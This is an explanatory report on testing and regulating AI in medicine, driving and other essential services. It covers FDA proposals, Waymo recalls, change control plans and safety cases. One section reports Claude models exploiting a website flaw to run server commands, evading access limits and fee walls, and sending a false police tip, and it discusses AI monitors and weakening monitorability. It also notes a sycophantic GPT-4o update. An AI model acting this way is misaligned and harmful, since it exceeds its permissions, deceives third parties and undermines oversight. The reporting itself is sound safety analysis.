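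A company that sells a medical chatbot often builds it on a model that another company trained. The seller can test the finished product, but it may not know what the supplier's training data contained. If the data included the test questions, a high score partly reflects memorization. Hospitals know even less, since they deal with the seller and may never speak to the supplier.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

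Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer about one condition. A chatbot asked about a cough replies with several paragraphs. It might name the right disease, recommend the right drug and fail to mention that the patient needs an X-ray this week. An assessor could still mark each reply as acceptable or not, but the resulting error rate would depend on what people use the model for:

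overall error rate = Σ (share of use for task i) × (error rate on task i)

Suppose hospital staff use a model for summaries 90% of the time and for drug doses 10% of the time, and it makes errors in 1% of summaries and 8% of doses. Its overall error rate is 1.7%. If staff find it convenient and start using it equally for both, the rate rises to 4.5%, even though the model and the patients are the same. The hospital can measure the error rate for each task separately, but only if it knows which tasks staff use the model for.

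### Benefits and errors in clinical use

One of the largest studies of a language model in live care took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The tool used an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at red warnings before continuing, but they still made the decision. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

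Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The benefit depended on how the rollout was managed as well as on the model. Early on, clinicians who could see the warnings left about as many serious problems unresolved as those who could not. After coaching and feedback, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% for clinicians who could see the warnings, compared with about 40% for those who could not.

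OpenAI staff helped to write the study. Its raters judged written records, so better notes may explain part of the improvement. There was no significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling no better. Penda had avoided much of the testing problem by giving a general-purpose model one narrow job. The notes were still free text, but the model answered the same few questions about each one.

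Models do less well when they have to write the whole plan. *First, do NOHARM* (David Wu, Fateme Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much each could help or harm the patient. The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. The best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher than generalist doctors on the study's safety score.

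About 77% of the errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. Omissions are hard for a supervising doctor to catch because nothing in a fluent plan shows that something is missing. The NHS readers had the same problem when their AI missed a cancer. But the models in this study worked alone on written cases, so the 22.2% is a rate of dangerous advice, some of which a doctor would have stopped.

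Safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability (r = 0.61 to 0.64). Squaring those correlations suggests that the existing tests account for around 40% of the differences in safety scores between models. A hospital that bought the model with the best test results would therefore be relying on a weak guide to safety.

### Good scores that patients could not use

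Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to join a control group that could use any source.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
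|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. Many left out important symptoms, and some did not pick out the correct suggestion from those the model offered. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

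The models were from 2024, and the gap could be smaller now because newer ones may generate better questions. But a test that gives a model the complete scenario cannot measure the gap for newer models either, because no patient takes part.

### The FDA's proposals

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Many products avoid its review by offering administrative help or general wellness advice. Ordinary chatbots are outside its authority, even though people ask them medical questions. The agency is designing rules for generative AI devices before it has approved any, while similar models are already widely used.

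Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, explains that the agency would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Software that scores a patient's risk of a future heart attack ranks low on independence, while software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department ranks higher. A chatbot can move up this scale during a single conversation, starting with general information and ending with instructions.

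The FDA is considering an approach to testing such devices that is modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would start with benchmarks of clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a clinic without affecting treatment. The agency would evaluate the finished product as users see it, rather than the underlying model alone. That seems right given the results from Britain, provided that patients take part in the tests when they are the users.

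The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger post-market surveillance, the monitoring of performance and harms in use. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would do this, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Lenz also notes that engineers normally derive a pass mark from a written specification, but the FDA's paper does not discuss how a developer should write one for software whose outputs vary. The lack of such a specification also separates machine learning from older safety engineering. A medical licensing exam does not replace it, because a model that passes may not know the many simple things that the exam leaves out and that examiners can assume a passing student knows.

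The FDA suggests a voluntary master file for suppliers that want to keep their methods secret. The supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications. This would help the regulator more than the device maker, which might still not see what the file contains.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is only a request for views and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

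### What developers, doctors and patients want

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two scales but wants clearer criteria for placing a device on them. It fears that companies will design products to fall just below a boundary. It also objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The weak link between exam scores and safety supports the Chamber on this point, though no list of tasks can cover everything people ask.

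The Chamber is less convincing about patients. It argues that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because patients use it, since information to discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose today. That is true of those two tools, but the FDA's concern is that patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer, and the British experiment found that people using the model were much less accurate than the model alone. The FDA could reasonably ask a developer that wants its patient tool treated like a doctor's tool to show that this gap is small.

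Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Developers know the most about the model, but a hospital knows more about its patients and what its staff type into it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and hospitals should vet and use them responsibly, but that vendors were "not always" doing their part.

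Patient groups tend to ask for wider oversight. Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more regulation of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies preferred existing rules to new requirements. The medical groups and the device companies each asked for an arrangement that gave them less work. If the FDA accepts more uncertainty before sale without settling who does the monitoring, patients bear the risk until it does.

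### When the model can act

AI agents can open websites, fill in forms and send messages, and small error rates add up over many steps. An agent with a 1% error rate at each step has about a 60% chance of completing a 50-step task without a mistake. Agents often notice and correct their own mistakes, such as misreading a page, so the real outcome may be much better, but they cannot take back a message they have sent.

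Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that some of the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a real website to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Models also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for opening web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little real harm. It notified the agencies and published few details, to avoid exposing the agencies' weaknesses.

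In July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

The police department had not bought Claude, tested it or connected it to anything. Like the San Francisco fire crews who met stalled robotaxis, the department had to deal with another organisation's AI, and it could not run the checks a hospital can run on its own software. It could require people to prove their identity before sending a tip, but that might scare away real witnesses.

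A false tip that is marked as spam does almost no harm, but a plausible one could waste days of detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. An error rate that looks excellent to the developer can also mean many false reports for the recipients. If agents carried out 100 million web tasks a month and one in a million produced a false report, a few small public offices would receive 100 a month between them.

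### Permissions, confirmation and logs

The simplest safeguard is to limit what an agent can access. A hospital could let an agent read appointment records but not change them, much as a waterworks can send data to an AI system without accepting commands from it. But permissions cannot stop an agent from misusing the access it has. For example, an agent that needs the web to look up a bus timetable may also be able to submit a form. Limits can also have gaps, as the link-shortening cases showed.

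Permissions also fail when people set them up wrongly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers earlier incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October report. A company can do that in a test, but an agent that books ambulances or orders drugs has to be connected to other systems.

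A confirmation step makes the agent wait for a person's approval before certain actions. It works well for rare, important actions such as large payments. If agents send 2,000 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, reviewing them takes more than eight hours, and automation bias makes the reviewer likely to stop reading carefully. Requiring approval only for risky actions saves time, but then somebody has to list those actions in advance and might leave out one such as submitting a form on a public website. The reviewer may also see only the agent's description of the proposed action, which can be wrong.

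Logs of what the agent did let a company reconstruct an incident and search for others like it, which is how Anthropic could check 481 million transcripts. Logs don't prevent incidents by themselves, and their value depends on how soon somebody reads them. If nobody looked for two months, an agent that sent one false report a week would have sent about eight. The logs also belong to whoever runs the agent, so the police could see the tip but not the steps that led to it.

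### Using AI to watch AI

People cannot read every log as it is written, so developers increasingly use one model to monitor another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But an agent that sends a false form through a connection it is allowed to use may not trigger such a check.

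Stopping an agent partway through a task can be dangerous in an essential service. If a monitor stops an agent that has cancelled a patient's old drug but not yet ordered the new one, the patient has neither. Engineers would have to design a fallback for every point at which the monitor might intervene, or make the two changes take effect together.

Monitors often check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release and tracks how well such monitoring works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.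 A hospital that relies on a monitor could therefore lose some of its protection by switching to a more capable model.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Because these were tests of hacking ability, they provide little evidence of how often an agent that books appointments would misbehave, but they do show that specialists who expected trouble could still miss it.

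AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical infrastructure and financial services among the settings where agents may work and where errors would matter most. Harmful actions there should be rare, so most of a monitor's alarms could be false, as with sepsis alarms at small hospitals. False alarms do more damage when the monitor blocks the actions it flags. If agents take 100,000 legitimate actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it blocks 1,000, some of which will be urgent in a hospital or control room.

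## Updating and repairing a system already in service

When a monitor or an accident report reveals a fault in an AI system, the developer usually repairs it with a software update. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake hose has to get every owner to a garage, and some owners never come. Waymo owns its driverless cars and can update the software in all of them within days, which is a safety advantage.

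An update that reaches every car quickly can also spread a new fault to all of them, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers. Updating also weakens the evidence gathered on the old version, such as Waymo's safe miles or a hospital's local validation. The developer has to weigh the known fault against any the update might introduce, and extra testing leaves the known fault in service for longer.

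### How one repair can cause another fault

In conventional software, a programmer can often correct a rule about braking without touching the code that reads traffic signs. A neural network is harder to change in one place, because the same internal numbers contribute to many different answers. A small training step that reduces the loss on example A also changes the loss on example B:

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

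A gradient is a list showing how much the loss would rise if each of the model's numbers rose slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and η is the size of the training step. Learning A also helps with B if the sum is positive, but makes the model worse at B if it is negative. For example, training a car to be less hesitant around parked delivery vans might also make it less hesitant around stopped ambulances. Engineers can mix old examples into the retraining, but this protects performance only on the kinds of cases those examples contain.

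An update can improve a model's overall accuracy while introducing errors that its users don't expect. Suppose a model misreads 5,000 of 100,000 scans, and an update corrects 3,000 of those errors but misreads 2,000 scans that the old version got right. Total errors fall to 4,000, but a radiologist who had learned where the old version was weak now faces 2,000 errors where it used to be reliable. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a model more accurate and still make the people working with it perform worse.

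### Catching a fault before every unit has it

Developers usually start with regression tests, which rerun stored cases to check that the new version still handles what the old one could. A computer can run thousands of these cases overnight, but the tests don't cover situations that nobody stored.

In shadow running, the new version processes live data alongside the old one, but only the old version's output is used. This suits a model that reads scans, because the scan is the same whichever version reads it. It is less informative for a car. If the old software waits at a junction where the new software would have pulled out, the log records the disagreement but not how other drivers would have reacted.

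A developer can also release the update to a few units first. If 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week gets the update, those cars drive 200,000 miles a week. If the update introduces a fault that causes one incident per million miles, the developer needs about 15 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing even one incident. With the update in every car, the first incident would come after about two days on average. Partial release therefore works well only against frequent faults. When the update is itself a repair, partial release also leaves the old fault in the other 95% of the cars in the meantime.

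### Waymo and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this feature began to conflict with stopping for school buses after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on.

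| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

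The recall came after the repair because, for software like this, a recall is mainly a formal report of a defect and its remedy. Waymo detected the first incident through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

Ordinary test driving might easily have missed the fault. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release and the end of the repair, with one citation per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet that drove a million miles would have had about an even chance of receiving none. A simulated stop behind a school bus would have been a much better test if it lasted long enough for the feature that clears the way to take effect.

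It is less clear how well the repair worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported a complaint from the Austin school district's lawyer that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had reassured the district about software updates. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. But the district told Education Week (2026) that violations continued after the December recall, when the staged rollout could no longer explain them, and it had documented 23 by the time the NTSB began investigating.

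NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the stated fix date. It kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

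The fact that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. By November 2026, Waymo's cars had driven roughly ten times as far since the repair as they had with the fault. Even if the repair had prevented 80% of incidents per mile, about two thirds of all incidents by then would still have come after it. The figure does show that the problem did not disappear. The later incidents could come from the same fault or from another one that the repair never addressed.

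Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal agencies are investigating that crash separately.

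### Waymo and closed freeways

Waymo's recall filing for the freeway problem, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), covers software going back to March 2022, not just one bad release. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Its cars had already driven on California freeways for years, but extending the service to the public gave an old weakness more chances to cause problems.

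On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles the one in the school bus incidents, where the software also put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one.

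Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June. The software repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help more. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished installing it by 29 June.

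On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, effective 11 November, and made the order public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incursions had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

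The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued freeway testing with trained specialists in the cars. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 closure.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the one for closed freeway lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. This makes trips longer, but it works regardless of how well the software recognises cones.

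The other recall, which did follow a collision, concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished installing the fix for this recall on 6 November.

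The June repair did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. The June filing describes 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November filing lists 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Comparing the two periods requires freeway mileage, which Waymo has not published separately. The June filing also mentions "other events" that it does not count, and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring.

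Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven made it in the Bay Area on another, as expected when cars run the same software. Quickly reporting a road closure to the whole fleet could keep later cars from repeating the mistake, even before engineers find the cause.

### Why the vehicle counts differ

Waymo's recall filings and NHTSA's query give five different totals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the May 2026 recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Waymo's cars use either the fifth or the sixth generation of its driving system, and not all the filings cover both.

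| Filing | Vehicles | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| School bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation with the affected software |
| Flooded road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation able to drive itself on freeways |
| School bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Waymo cars under review for the December recall |
| Both recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

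Most of the differences arise because the fleet grew and the counts include different vehicle generations. The November recalls cover 617 more cars than the June recall, at least partly because they include the sixth generation. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one press report also gave 3,871 for the November recalls, but that is the June figure. It is unclear why the school bus query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, though Waymo may have retired some of the cars.

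Adding the totals together could count the same car more than once, since it can appear in every filing. The totals also do not show how many cars drove incorrectly, because each recall covers every car with the relevant software, whether or not it ever encountered a school bus.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The maker of a medical device in the United States generally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This review gives the FDA a chance to catch a bad update, but it can also delay a good one by months. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

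The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 divides a plan for changing an AI device into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results a version must achieve. Last, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

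The FDA therefore approves a method before anyone knows what it will produce. Under the plan, the maker can release a new version only if it passes the agreed tests, and then documents the change. A change that the plan does not describe, or a change to the testing protocol itself, may need a new application.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the subject illustrates which changes an agreed plan can cover, using a program that monitors intensive care patients for signs that their condition is becoming unstable. The plan could include retraining the program to give fewer false alarms without missing more patients. But if the program turns out to be able to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker cannot add that claim under the plan, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

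Plans can so far cover only part of the market. The FDA had listed about 520 AI devices before Congress passed the law, roughly a third of the number it had authorised by September 2026. Few of those 520 devices can have had a plan when first authorised, although a maker can apply to add one later.

If a plan allows each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, five updates could each pass and together reduce sensitivity by five points. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this. Side effects are harder to guard against. Waymo found that a change in prediction had caused a fault in yielding, and that release would have passed if the plan had tested only the predictions.

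### Frozen models, planned changes and continuous learning

A developer can also leave a model frozen, or let it keep learning from new cases while in use.

| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Old test results still describe the software | Drift and known faults go uncorrected |
| Planned changes | Each version can be tested before release | Repairs wait for the next release |
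| Continuous learning | The model adapts quickly to new conditions | It may change before anyone can test it |

A model that is never updated is easier to check, but it is not necessarily safe. The first Epic sepsis model stayed the same when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients it was used on, and a hospital that never updates its systems cannot fix the faults it finds.

Continuous learning deals with drift directly, but it makes validation results go out of date faster. A sepsis model that updates itself every night would need a new validation every day, but a small hospital may see only one sepsis case every three days, too few to test each version. The model would also learn from records that its own alerts had influenced. If 100 hospitals each let their copy learn separately, they would soon have 100 different models, and a fault found in one might not exist in the others.

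Planned changes are the best default for most essential services because they leave time for testing between versions. Some automatic adjustment can be reasonable when it is easy to limit. For instance, a hospital might let software move an alert threshold within a narrow range and require a person to approve any change outside that range.

### When a supplier changes the model

A service that rents a general-purpose model over the internet may have no control over the model's updates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer would hardly have noticed the marks, but a program that ran the code directly would have stopped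 working.

Suppliers' own tests can miss important changes in a system's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Excessive agreement could be dangerous for a patient who asks a chatbot whether it is all right to stop taking a drug.

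Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, which prevents most unannounced changes until the supplier retires that version. The customer then has to validate a replacement by the supplier's deadline. If a hospital needs four months to test a new version and gets three months' notice, it must either switch before testing is finished or do without the tool for a month.

The same version of a model can behave differently if the supplier's computers run it differently. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse, although the company had not changed the models on purpose. In the worst hour, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

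A hospital can look for such changes by sending the same questions every night and comparing the scores. Small changes are hard to detect this way. With 200 questions and an independent 10% chance of error on each, the score will often vary by up to four percentage points in either direction by chance. More questions would narrow that range, but the hospital would still learn of a change only after it had happened.

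Supplier updates also fit poorly with predetermined change control plans. A device maker has to describe its changes in advance, and it cannot describe a change that another company has not announced. Its plan could cover moving from one dated version to the next, with the same tests each time. This would work only if its contract with the supplier guaranteed that the old version would stay available until the tests were finished.

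## Safety cases and technical standards

When a supplier replaces a model, a hospital has to work out which of its old test results still apply. This is easier if the hospital has a safety case, because a safety case links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Organisations often use safety cases to decide whether to build, buy, license or deploy a system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

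Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide a case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is observations, such as test results, that directly support some of the claims. The argument explains why the top claim must be true if the smaller claims beneath it are true. Without the argument, even excellent test results do not show that the tests covered the right things.

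### A small case for a stroke alert

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys software to look for strokes on brain scans. The software moves flagged scans to the top of the radiologists' queue, but radiologists still read every scan. Before the hospital had the software, stroke patients waited an average of 40 minutes for a radiologist to read their scans. The top claim of the safety case might be: "For adults scanned in our emergency department, version 3 of the software shortens the wait for most stroke patients and does not lengthen it for the rest."

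| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the test scans resemble those of future patients | 2,000 of the hospital's own scans from last year, 200 of them showing strokes | The scanners and the mix of patients stay the same |
| Performance: the software flags at least 85% of strokes and at most 10% of other scans | It flagged 184 of the 200 strokes and 126 of the 1,800 other scans | The diagnoses used to mark the test are right |
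| Staff response: radiologists read flagged scans in about 10 minutes and the rest in about 40 | Recorded reading times from a three-month trial | Staff keep working as they did in the trial |
| Fallback: if the software stops, all scans return to the ordinary queue within five minutes | Monthly drills, some of them at night | Somebody notices that the software has stopped |

The argument connects the rows. If the test scans resemble future ones, the software should flag about 92% of strokes (95% confidence interval roughly 87% to 95%). If radiologists respond as they did in the trial, flagged patients wait less and unflagged patients wait as long as before, as does everyone if the software fails.

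The top claim depends on all four sub-claims, so it is less certain than any one of them. If the hospital is 95% sure of each sub-claim and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 81% sure (0.95⁴) that all four are true.

The assumption most likely to fail is that staff will keep working as they did in the trial, when stroke patients waited an average of 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 40, or about 12 minutes. Suppose that a year later, radiologists have come to treat an unflagged scan as reassuring and leave it for 90 minutes. The average wait rises only to about 16 minutes, still much less than the 40 minutes patients would wait without the software. But if the hospital sees 400 strokes a year, the software misses 32 of them, and those patients now wait 50 minutes longer than they would have without it. The top claim is then false, even though the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

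In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby trace the software failures behind modern aircraft accidents to the safety requirements or the hazard analysis behind them. They write that none of these accidents came from a failure to check the software against its requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the plane's designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

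A hospital can monitor a weak assumption with a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that, when crossed, means part of the safety case may no longer hold. Here the hospital could track the average wait for unflagged scans and investigate if it rises above 45 minutes. That would reveal the problem long before it showed up in the number of patients left disabled.

### Evidence for the learned component

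Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for producing the evidence in the first two rows. AMLAS has six stages. Developers of the stroke software would:

1. Define what the model does within the hospital's wider system.
2. Turn the hospital's safety needs into requirements for the model, such as a minimum sensitivity.
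3. Collect data that meet written standards, for example on how many scans come from each type of scanner.
4. Train the model and record why they chose its design.
5. Test it on scans that they did not use in training.
6. Install it and check that it still meets the requirements in the real system.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a reusable pattern for that part of the argument. The whole process produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to software that brakes for pedestrians.

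AMLAS applies only to models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out. It therefore fits the stroke model well, but not a model that keeps learning in use. It would also do little to reveal that radiologists had started to neglect unflagged scans.

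### What published cases leave out

The SMIRK safety case is unusually open. Researchers from universities and industry published a complete case for the learned component, along with the software, so anyone can look for gaps. But SMIRK is a demonstration that runs in a simulator under deliberately narrow conditions. An ideal case would cover a whole vehicle on real roads, including how the driver reacts when the car brakes for no obvious reason.

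Commercial developers tend to publish the claims in their safety cases without the evidence. In 2021, the truck company Aurora released an outline of its safety case, with claims about how its vehicles drive, how they handle failures and how the company learns from experience. The outline is much closer to the scope of an ideal case, but an outsider can only check whether a type of claim is missing, not whether the claims are true. Companies have some good reasons to keep the evidence secret, since it can include private data and details that would help attackers. A regulator or an independent assessor could still examine it in confidence.

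### How the main standards divide the work

A driverless car may fail to brake for a child because a broken wire has cut off its camera. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262) covers hazards like this, in which electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. It explicitly excludes how well equipment performs when nothing is wrong with it.

A camera can work as designed and still be dazzled by low sun. Such a case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers harm from an inadequate design or specification. According to ISO, the standard's 2019 predecessor also covered foreseeable misuse and left faults to ISO 26262.

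The division is harder to apply to a neural network than to a camera. If a model misses the child because few children appeared in its training data, it is hard to say whether the model malfunctioned or performed as designed. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers both possibilities for AI. Developers have to derive safety requirements, consider the quality and completeness of their data, design the system to limit the effects of errors, and produce evidence for an overall safety argument.

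The car may also have relied on an outdated map or a slow reply from remote staff. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain, including any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety. It includes long lists of topics for developers to consider, but describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not cover how well people pay attention in cars with driver assistance.

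ISO 14971 sets out the terms, principles and process of risk management for medical devices, as Med-Tech News' *Revisions made to ISO 14971 standard* explains. The maker of the stroke software would list hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and keep checking them after the software is sold. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying this process to machine learning (ISO, 2026). The guidance adds no new requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). It also excludes large language models and other generative AI, so it would not help the maker of a medical chatbot.

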